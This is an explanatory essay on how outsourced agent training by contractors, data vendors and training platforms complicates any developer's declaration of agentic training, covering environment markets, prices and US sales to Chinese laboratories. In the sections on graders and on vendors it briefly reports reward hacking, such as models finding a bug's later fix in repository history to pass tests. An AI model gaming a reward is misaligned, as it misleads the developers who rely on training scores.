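# Outsourced agent training: when work done by subsidiaries, contractors and data vendors counts as the developer's own

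## What is a declaration of agentic training, and why does it matter who does the training?

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps with little human help, acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents run on large language models, which are first trained to predict text and then trained further to act. Some researchers argue that developers should build AI as a tool, without this autonomy or at least without its strongest forms. To enforce a rule like this, regulators would need to know how each model gained its abilities, and the obvious way to find out is to require the developer to tell them. A training declaration here means a developer's statement to a regulator or inspector of how it trained a model. The declaring entity is the company that makes the statement and answers for it.

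No AI law now in force forbids agents or requires a developer to declare whether it trained one, though some require developers to document their training. A law that did either would face a problem from the start, because developers can have others do the training, and vendors already sell much of what goes into it.

### The training loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. It divides an agent built on a language model into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs its tools and passes back the results. Agentic training changes the model by rewarding success at multi-step tasks done with tools or software, or by having the model imitate successful attempts.

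Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug. It receives a bug report and an environment, in this case a copy of a code repository where it can open files and run commands. The model writes a command, the environment returns the output, such as an error message, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The attempt ends when the model signals that it has finished or runs out of turns. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) represents an attempt of T turns as a trajectory τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it.

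A grader then scores the attempt. In that paper the score is 1 or 0 and comes from tests on the state of the environment, so the form of the trajectory doesn't affect it. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes a more elaborate grader, which combines a score s from a program and a score c from a language model, both between 0 and 1, in a weighted geometric mean, s^w × c^(1−w). With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5, and if either score is 0, the reward is 0. Choices like this determine which behaviour the training strengthens, and a careless one teaches the model to satisfy the test without doing the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes this "reward hacking" as the common failure of such training.

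The last step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Usually, the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the scores. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable, roughly in proportion to these differences. This is reinforcement learning, and a developer repeats it over thousands of tasks.

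Agentic training takes a good deal of infrastructure. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, each coding attempt gets its own small virtual machine. The tests run inside it, and the system destroys it when the attempt ends. A later inspector could examine the templates the machines started from, and the trajectories if anyone had kept them, but not the machines themselves.

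### Learning from recordings

The second route uses imitation instead of trial and error. Usually a stronger model does the task, and the developer trains its own model to reproduce the recorded actions. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls this the dominant method for open software-engineering agents.

Training an agent can be very cheap. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) report training a coding agent of 32 billion parameters solely by having it imitate recordings of a teacher model's work. This cost about $2,000, or 40 days on a single AI chip, including the cost of making the recordings. The agent solved 49.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, when it could view 32,000 tokens of text at a time. The team estimates that reaching the same performance with reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much. They also used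 no conventional grader. The teacher model changed some code, then tried to reproduce the change from a written description, and the team kept a recording if enough lines of the two versions matched. Stricter checking made hardly any difference at the scale they tested. A declaration that covered only rewards and graders would therefore miss a model like theirs.

Shen and colleagues note that a model trained to imitate a teacher is largely limited by the teacher's ability, and that at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve further.

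Imitation is easier to divide between firms than reinforcement learning, and for the question of who does the training, this matters more than cost. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces its own trajectories, so whoever runs the training loop needs the weights, or at least close working access to the model. In imitation, one firm can make the recordings and another can train on them a year later, without either having seen the other's systems.

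NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows how several outside sources can contribute to the training of a single model. To teach the model to use a computer terminal, NVIDIA assembled about 370,000 conversations in which another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, acted as the agent. Recordings of software repairs came from models by MiniMax and Qwen. For search, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on problems that need 50 to 100 searches each, and used two outside models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, as teachers. The passage on search does not name the vendors. Much of the behaviour that Nemotron learned to copy came from models that NVIDIA had not trained. None of this was improper, and NVIDIA published it voluntarily.

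Some methods fall between the two routes. *Cowork-Gym* also describes one in which the student itself acts in the environment while a teacher, already trained for agentic work, guides what it learns. A declaration form with one box for rewards and another for recordings would not suit this method well.

### What a declaration would contain, and who would need one

A declaration of agentic training has no standard form, but a useful one would follow the training loop and identify the starting model, the tasks and environments, the graders, the source of any imitated trajectories, the computing power used, and the firm that carried out each step. The graders need their own entry because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents*, a released research agent typically comes with its model and training data but without a reward specification that outsiders could rerun.

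A declaration of agentic training would record only training. A harness can turn a model without agentic training into a kind of agent, though Shen and colleagues point out that a model that cannot produce valid tool calls is useless as a coding agent, even if it is otherwise capable.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal that most plainly needs a declaration. It argues that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems that could plan over long periods far better than people do, because tests are unlikely to expose such an agent's dangerous tendencies. If that is right, governments have to rely on the record of how a developer trained a model where they cannot rely on tests. The paper proposes mandatory reporting along with controls on production.

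Other proposals are less closely connected to declarations. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out a research plan for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They discuss enforcement only in general terms, leaving it to legislation and treaties. They trace the danger of agents to reinforcement learning and to the imitation of people. They also concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. No account of the system's training would reveal this use. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's case for "tool AI" rests on how a system behaves. Developers would register a model with a national authority if it were strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would need prior approval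 if it were strong in all three.

The most detailed reporting duty is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would require each state to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps) before it began, and to provide all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total computation. The run would need inspectors' approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty sets its thresholds by the amount of computation, whether or not the result is an agent.

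That threshold is low for large models but high for some agentic training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to reach it, or about 117 chip-days. Training the coding agent in *SERA* took 40 chip-days. If those chips were of similar power, the whole project would have used roughly a third of the computation that a state must report. The model was small and posed no threat, but the example shows that a threshold on computation is a poor way to detect agentic training.

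### Alder and Birch

The draft treaty binds states, and each state would answer for "any entity within its jurisdiction", so it matters less there which company did what. It matters more when a company signs a declaration, because a company is a legal person, separate from its owners and from every other company. It holds property, makes contracts and owes duties in its own name. The English courts settled this in 1897 in the case of Aron Salomon, a bootmaker who had turned his business into a company and kept nearly all the shares. When the company failed, he was not liable for its debts. Other legal systems follow the same principle, with exceptions. By default, then, a company's statement about "our training" covers what that company did.

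Suppose a developer, Alder, hires a contractor, Birch, in which it owns no shares. Alder trains a large model to predict text and answer questions politely, then sends the weights to Birch. Birch builds several thousand environments, writes the graders, runs the training loop for two months and sends back a capable agent. Alder then declares, "We carried out no agentic training on this model." This is literally true, and Birch declares nothing because it is not the developer and releases no model.

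Alder may well have chosen Birch for ordinary practical reasons. Reinforcement learning needs isolated environments, distributed computing and people who can keep an unstable process running. Shen and colleagues count an average of 12 or more authors on recent papers that use it for software agents. Birch may simply be better at this work, or cheaper. Alder could equally have chosen Birch so that it could sign the declaration. There is no evidence of how common that motive would be, because no such declaration exists yet.

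Whether or not Alder hired Birch to avoid declaring the training, the inspector has an accurate document that doesn't show that the model is an agent. A rule that covered only deliberate avoidance would miss developers that outsource for ordinary reasons, who are probably the larger group, and would require proof of why Alder's managers hired Birch. Motive could still affect the penalty, but it seems a bad basis for deciding what belongs in the declaration.

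An attribution rule determines when one party's training counts as another's. It has to specify which parties and activities it covers, and how much the declaring entity must know.

A rule for deciding whose training counts as the developer's own could be based on ownership, control, or whom the work was done for. Alder has no stake in Birch, so an ownership test would not cover their arrangement, but a test based on whom Birch did the work for would. The rule must also specify how far down the chain of contractors it applies, since Birch may have hired someone too.

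Deciding which activities count as agentic training is harder than it looks. If Birch instead sold Alder 50,000 recorded trajectories and never touched Alder's weights, Alder would do the training itself. The declaration would then be false if agentic training includes imitation, but true if the drafters meant only reinforcement learning. Whether Birch's work counts as training is less clear. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and Birch optimised no parameters by making the recordings. A definition broad enough to cover the recordings might also cover the work of the programmer who wrote the tests and the cloud company that rented out the chips.

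Even when everyone is honest, a developer may not know how its data was made. Suppose Birch sells Alder a large collection of technical text, a tenth of which consists of agent trajectories rewritten as prose. Alder never asked about this, and Birch never mentioned it. If the declaration covers only what Alder knows, Alder does best by not asking. If Alder must answer for everything upstream, it is vouching for work that it cannot see and that Birch may regard as a trade secret. Aguirre's method of counting computation follows the stricter rule, so a model's total includes the computation used to prepare its data and to train any larger model that supplied its examples, whoever ran it. To calculate that total, Alder would need Birch's records, and it would have to secure the right to them in the contract before the work began.

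## What do data vendors and environment companies supply?

In the example of Alder and Birch, the contractor built the environments, wrote the graders and ran the training loop. A few firms in this business have begun to run training for customers, but most sell only environments, tasks, graders, recorded demonstrations and experts' time, and the developer runs the loop itself. These sales don't count as training under Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run, but what is sold still determines much of what a model learns to do.

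### The products

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, give examples of what a developer might buy. One is a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb, with realistic listings, prices and filters. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model receives a structured description of the page and replies with clicks and typed text, and the grader checks the final answer. Another example is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often holds a single task, because setting up another repository costs little.

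The grader seems to be the hardest part to get right. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of correction. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may find the programmers' eventual fix in the repository's later history. Even well-known tasks have faults. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the data industry, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems on which Shen and colleagues tested their agent, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. A vendor can introduce such faults without handling the buyer's weights.

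A developer can use software to make many coding tasks with little human work and without a vendor. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes SWE-rebench, a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 repositories. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate. A program then ran the tests and kept the task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix and every test that had failed then passed after it. These and other filters left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the candidates. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

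Work on tax returns, medical records and legal memos has no ready-made test suite, so developers pay for experts. Kourabi and Patel describe contracts, usually lasting at least three months, in which doctors, lawyers or bankers design tasks, write out the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts themselves. They often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a language model applies it. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes an evaluation suite for which the vendor Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of skilled labour.

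The boundary between vendor and developer is also least clear for expert labour. OpenAI processes contractors' data on an internal platform called Feather, so a lawyer might find work through a vendor but do it in OpenAI's own system, following OpenAI's instructions. The vendor would then be acting much like a recruitment agency.

### The sellers

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment tool and now draws on more than 5 million experts. Surge AI, an older company, has more than 1 million labellers and experts, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes Handshake as a student and graduate job network and Turing as a supplier of technical staff, and says both have moved into AI data. All four companies used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber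 and Denain that the main advantage of these large firms is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Mechanize focuses on software engineering, while some others hire overseas programmers to copy the websites of delivery companies. Most firms keep their environments secret and sell them under exclusive contracts, but Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly.

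Vendors also buy from one another. Deeptune, a New York start-up, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. According to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Deeptune supplied both AI developers and Mercor, so a developer that bought from Mercor might have received Deeptune's software without dealing with Deeptune. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, personally invested in Deeptune in March 2026, and Mercor bought the company in July. Deeptune was then a subsidiary rather than a supplier, but the same people were still copying the same applications. Before July, a declaration that named only the firm on the invoice would have omitted Deeptune.

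Some suppliers are ordinary software companies rather than data companies. Barber and Denain point to AI developers' partnerships with such companies, including Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They don't know the terms, but think it likely that the software companies often help create environments or tasks. A regulator that kept a register of data vendors would probably overlook an online-payments company such as Stripe.

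### Prices

Nobody publishes a price list, so the best figures come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at environment start-ups, the largest AI developers and "neolabs", an industry term for newer developers such as Cursor. The sample is small and anonymous, and some interviewees sell the things they were pricing, so the figures are better read as ranges that insiders recognise than as averages.

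Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like the workplace chat program Slack. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

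Suppose Alder buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for $1 million. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, so Alder would spend another $2.4 million training on them. The vendor would receive 29% of the total, compared with 8% if the tasks cost $200 each and 45% if they cost $2,000. At all three prices, Alder spends more on computing than on the tasks. This helps explain why buyers care so much about quality, since a broken $1,000 task also wastes about $2,400 of computing.

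The value of a task also depends on whose model is training on it. If every attempt fails, the training program has no successes to compare with the failures. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate will fail all of 64 attempts with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, and all of 128 attempts with probability of about 8%. A developer may also discard a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time. Someone therefore has to try the tasks on a model roughly as strong as the buyer's. A set that suits one developer may be useless to another, and to that extent the better tasks are closer to custom work than to off-the-shelf products.

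### What each side knows

Reinforcement learning is the main use of this material. One employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that customers ask for it perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking, which tests a finished model. That figure is one person's impression, but the study as a whole also indicates that reinforcement learning is the larger use. A third use is making recordings for models to imitate. According to one founder, developers that trail the leaders tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working.

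The same environment serves all three purposes, and the vendor often cannot tell which the buyer has in mind. Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used environments to make recordings and how much for reinforcement learning, and the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer". An honest vendor could therefore tell an inspector what it had sold, to whom and when, but not whether the buyer had trained an agent with it. An attribution rule that made the vendor declare the training would force it to guess. The buyer knows what it did with the environment but may not know who or what wrote the tasks, so neither party could complete a full declaration alone.

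An environment can contribute to a model that did not exist when the vendor delivered it. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop and train ChatGPT Agent. A developer pays for such a copy once and reuses it for later models. The developer also keeps the trajectories from earlier runs and uses them in later training. By the time a later model is trained, the vendor may have closed or been sold.

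Barber and Denain also found that developers are bringing the work in-house, which is important for attribution. One founder said there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Developers avoid the vendor's margin this way, and in some fields, such as AI research, they know more than any vendor does. They also keep their priorities secret, because a list of the environments a company has ordered is a fair guide to what its next model will do. Several developers mostly stopped using the vendor Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because they feared Meta would see what data they wanted. Developers would presumably object just as strongly to a declaration that made their purchases public, so a regulator would have to keep the declared purchases confidential.

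Work is easy to attribute to a developer when its own staff do it, and harder when a vendor works closely with the developer. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often the first customer of a new one, and gives some of them exclusive contracts and advice on how to build. They also believe that Anthropic makes vendors follow set technical frameworks in most fields. An environment that a vendor builds to Anthropic's specification, for Anthropic alone, differs from in-house work mainly in who employs the programmers. A vendor that sells the same finished product to five developers is much further from in-house work, but the industry calls both kinds of company "vendors".

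A developer's records may be incomplete too. The Information reported that at some AI companies individual teams or researchers often make their own deals with data start-ups, while at others, such as OpenAI, a central data team manages them. Kourabi and Patel describe purchasing at Google DeepMind as decentralised, with researchers from different teams choosing the environments. A company that buys this way would have to find out what its staff had bought before it could sign anything.

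### The market in late 2026

Mercor has grown quickly since those interviews. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that it raised the money on 10 November, at twice its valuation of October 2025. Foody had said in July that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, which means revenue of about $167 million that month, multiplied by twelve. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a financial document obtained by The Information showing revenue of $614 million for the first six months, more than in the whole of 2025. That averages about $102 million a month, which is lower than the June figure but more reliable. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

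About 91% of that revenue came from developers of AI models. Mercor forecasts that their share will fall to less than a third by 2030, and that the rest will come from start-ups and large companies in other industries that want agents fitted to their own work. If the forecast is right, a declaration regime designed for a few famous laboratories would have to deal with banks and retailers that train their own agents or have someone else train them.

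The valuation of AfterQuery, which also sells training data, rose faster, from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. In September 2025, Hovde estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI laboratory spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation companies. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

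China now has its own vendors. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as lead investor and Tencent taking part. Both investors develop AI, so they are also potential customers. 硅星人Pro gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a workplace task with the complete sequence of operations. These are close to the American prices for tasks. The same article reports that buyers have become stricter, testing whether purchased data improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data is poor. It also reports claims that some vendors sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement attached. If that is true, a developer could unknowingly give a false account of where its data came from.

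### The dispute over sales to China

This obscure trade became a political issue in the United States in 2026 because American vendors were selling to Chinese developers as well as American ones. Forbes reported on 5 August that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. This widely repeated figure is less reliable than its popularity suggests. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data labelling in general and that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

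The known parts don't easily add up to the total either. Roko's Basilisk puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more, and Mercor's Chinese business at about 2% of its revenue in the second quarter. Even on annualised revenue of $2 billion, Mercor's share would be only $40 million a year. That leaves about $400 million for Surge and the other vendors, but in January Kourabi and Patel put Surge's entire revenue nearer to $1 billion a year. The total could still be right if Surge sells a lot in China or if AfterQuery's Chinese revenue is well above $50 million, but it could also be much too high. If it is right, it averages about $83 million per Chinese laboratory, a twelfth of Hovde's estimate of a leading laboratory's annual spending.

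There is better evidence that some sales took place. On 11 November, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories, though EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied and that the list does not show that all nine sold environments. ChinaTalk said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played "a huge part" in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They offer no measurement to support this.

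A guide that Mercor published in September suggests how much purchased tasks can improve a model. Mercor further trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was advertising its own product, and the test tasks may have resembled the training tasks more closely than a customer's work would. Still, a gain of 11 percentage points from fewer than 2,000 tasks makes it plausible that such sales matter. At the prices above, the tasks would cost about $2 million, which any of these laboratories could afford.

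Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that a company wanting government business should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI" (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). This condition would not ban the sales. It would bind only vendors that want government contracts, and only for customers on the Pentagon's list. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Surge had held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and that Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July. A vendor in Surge's position might well decide that its Chinese customers were worth more than government contracts.

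#### Whether any law covers the sales

Dagher says "virtually no laws" govern them, and no rule aimed at them appears to have come into force by early December 2026. The closest is the Justice Department's Data Security Program. In February 2024 President Biden issued an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The department then wrote the rules, which were in place by April 2025. They prohibit or restrict the sale of Americans' personal data in bulk to China and other "countries of concern". But section 202.249 excludes data that does not relate to an individual, such as a simulated spreadsheet with accounting tasks. The program could still apply to a vendor that sold bulk records of real people's behaviour, if those records counted as covered personal data.

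Dagher argues that the government could stop the sales under the existing statute. The present rule would not stop them, so the president would have to issue a new order and the Justice Department would have to write a new rule. Dagher's proposed rule would cover "AI development services", from experts' written reasoning to environments for reinforcement learning, and would prohibit direct sales to a list of Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who really owned the customer and what the customer would train with the data, and it would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.

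The plan exempts publicly available environments and datasets, partly for legal reasons. The First Amendment protects speech, and the Berman Amendment to the emergency-powers statute bars the president from using that statute to regulate "informational materials". Dagher hopes to avoid both limits by regulating services that vendors perform to a customer's specification rather than information itself.

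The plan does not clearly cover datasets that are made for more than one customer. EconoTimes reports that Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to many buyers. Such a dataset is not public, so the exemption would not apply, but it is also hard to call it a tailored service because no customer specified it. A ban on tailored work would give vendors a reason to sell more ready-made products. Chinese buyers would then lose the fit between task and model that makes the best environments valuable. That would be a real loss, but they would keep the rest of the value.

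The duty to ask about use has a similar weakness. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that vendors often don't know what their customers do with an environment. A contract could require the customer to tell the vendor, but the vendor couldn't check the answer. Questions about ownership are easier because a third party can look up the answers.

Dagher expects the objection that data is too hard to control, and replies that vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, so checking them is much easier than checking the millions of users of an AI service. The statute would also encourage informers, because existing law pays people who report violations 10% to 30% of the penalty, from a pool of $300 million. Each large vendor uses tens of thousands of contractors who might notice something. Even a rule that was sometimes evaded would raise China's costs, as the rules on chips do. These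 arguments are good when applied to large vendors, and by one industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. They are weaker for a firm of 15 people with two customers, and weaker still for coding tasks that a program can extract from GitHub.

How much a ban would achieve depends on whether Chinese developers could replace what they lost. Dagher thinks they could not do so soon, and cites Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But in a passage that the blogger bayesiansapien (2026) quotes, Lambert also says that Chinese researchers spend a good deal of time building environments themselves, because the data they could buy was relatively poor. They had therefore learned to manage without vendors. By October,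 according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), ByteDance had switched completely from internal data to buying data from outside on a large scale, partly because it had decided not to distil other companies' models. A ban now would hurt ByteDance more than it would have in 2024, but it would also send business to UniPat and its competitors. It would not cover Appen, an Australian company that Palazzolo reports is increasingly serving Chinese developers.

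#### The Chinese reply and Mercor's plans

The Chinese reply came in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Global Times commentary that People's Daily also carried. It argues that the two countries' industries complement each other, with American firms offering expert-level work and Chinese firms offering cheap, large-scale annotation and knowledge of local language. The commentary presents the trade as a matter of cost and quality, and warns that American companies will lose credibility abroad if politicians can use government contracts to dictate whom they sell to. It does not discuss the military connections that McCaul alleged. The Chinese government may be less relaxed about data than the commentary implies, since Dagher reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of their key training data.

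*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) cites two people with knowledge of the plan, who say Mercor will open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 4 December) reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. The head of Mercor confirmed that it had Chinese customers, put them at under 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The earlier figure of 2% was for a single quarter, so both figures can be correct.

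### An environment as a regulated input

Governments restrict the sale of advanced chips to slow the training of powerful models. Restricting the sale of environments would work less well, because an environment is a set of files that can be copied, while only one company can use a chip at a time. A regulator could count the environments a vendor sold, but not the copies in use. After someone broke into Mercor's systems in 2026 and four terabytes of data leaked, according to 硅星人Pro, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* described America's advantage in specialised data as rapidly vanishing.

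It is also unclear what counts as an environment. If any repository with a test suite does, GitHub has millions of them, and a rule that covered them all would cover ordinary programming. Kourabi and Patel believe that AI companies are buying defunct start-ups just for their private code, which they can use to make new environments. When it is sold, that code is still only a failed company's product. A narrower rule could cover only what a firm builds or adapts for training models, but whether it applied would depend on what the work was for, which the vendor may not know and the buyer may not disclose.

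Regulators may do better to restrict environments by the content of their tasks than to restrict all environments. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent's request for data covered cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems as well as finance. ChinaTalk warned of possible dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology, though it did not establish that any of the reported sales involved them. A regulator could restrict a few fields like these and leave tasks such as filing expense reports alone. That would suit a government worried about particular dangers, but it would do little for one that wanted to limit agents in general, because a model can learn to plan and persist over many steps by filing expense reports.

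A declaration regime is less demanding than an export ban because it only has to track purchases, not prevent them. Alder could list all the environments it had bought, with the seller, the date and the models it had used each one on. Birch could separately report its sales, and an inspector could compare the two lists. Copying environments would matter less than under a ban, because the duty to declare would apply to their use. The inspector would have to rely on Alder's own records for any environments Alder built itself.

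Even a complete list of purchases would not show that Alder had trained an agent. A company that builds only tools has to test its model on multi-step tasks to be sure it cannot act as an agent, and would buy the same environments from the same vendors. Companies buying environments for testing are a small minority today, if the estimate of 10 to 20 requests for reinforcement learning for every one for benchmarking is roughly right. Under a law against agents, they might be most of the market.

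## Can another company run a whole stage of agent training?

Most vendors sell material for a training loop that the developer runs itself. Alder could also hand over all or part of the loop. Birch might only rent machines to Alder, or it might operate a platform that runs reinforcement learning on Alder's instructions. It might train Alder's weights under contract and return them, as in the original example. Or it might train its own model and give Alder only recordings of that model at work. The records each company has would differ greatly between these arrangements.

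| Arrangement | Who chooses the reward | Who holds the weights | Who has the logs | What Alder's own records contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Alder | Alder, on Birch's hardware | Alder, while Birch has usage and billing data | The whole training run |
| Training platform | Alder | Birch, and Alder too if it can download them | Both, in varying proportions | Tasks, grader, scores and job history |
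| Contract training | Birch, within the contract's terms | Both during the work, then Alder | Birch | A contract, invoices, and the weights before and after |
| Supply of trajectories | Birch, for its own model | Each company holds its own model's | Birch for the original training, Alder for the imitation | Recorded attempts and an ordinary imitation run |

### Rented machines

When Alder rents chips, its own engineers install the software, write the grader and start the run. The cloud company may learn very little about it. *Special considerations*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the company collects aggregated and anonymised operating data for one feature of its large training clusters, with no human review of the training itself. If that is typical, a cloud company could tell an inspector how many chips Alder had used and for how long, but not whether Alder had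 trained an agent or a translation system.

The training is clearly Alder's. Counting it as the cloud company's too would produce a second, less detailed declaration, though the rental records would be useful for checking Alder's computation figures.

### Training platforms

A platform takes over more of the work. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the client uploads a set of tasks and a grader, and OpenAI runs the training loop. The client follows the average reward during training and then uses the finished model through OpenAI's ordinary interface, while OpenAI keeps the weights. The service is typically used for specialist questions with a single answer, such as a medical diagnosis, but a client can also reward the model for its tool calls, which makes the service a borderline case of agentic training.

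OpenAI is closing this fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service probably ended earlier in practice, because it supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and the versions clients had trained.

The closure could also leave an inspector with fewer records. During each job, OpenAI stored the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores in a companion product for evaluations, where the client could view them. According to the same list of closures, that product was to become read-only at the end of October and shut down on 30 November. If an inspector asks a client in 2027 how it trained its model, the client may have only the records it exported.

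A training platform can belong to a different company from the one that made the model. In May 2026 Microsoft was offering reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and, in a private preview, of GPT-5. Each run involves three companies: OpenAI made the starting model, Microsoft operates the platform and the client supplies the grader.

Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines, leaves much more to the client. According to its documentation, the client's own program contains the training loop and the measure of success, and sends short commands to the service. One command makes the model generate text, another works out how the weights should change and a third applies the change. Thinking Machines manages the chips. The service is still active, and Thinking Machines released a new version of the *Tinker Python SDK*, the software clients use to reach it, on 24 November 2026. Because the client's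 program directs each step, the client can keep a full log. Thinking Machines processes the same text but has less reason to know what the text is for.

Clients can also download what they have trained, and the file may be small. Tinker uses a method called LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, so that the model uses W + BA. The width of the thin matrices is called the "rank", and an example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* sets it to 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 32 contain 262,144 in total, or 1.6% as many. A company could therefore pass on the result of agentic training as a small file that works only with the base model, and a declaration that listed only complete models would leave it out.

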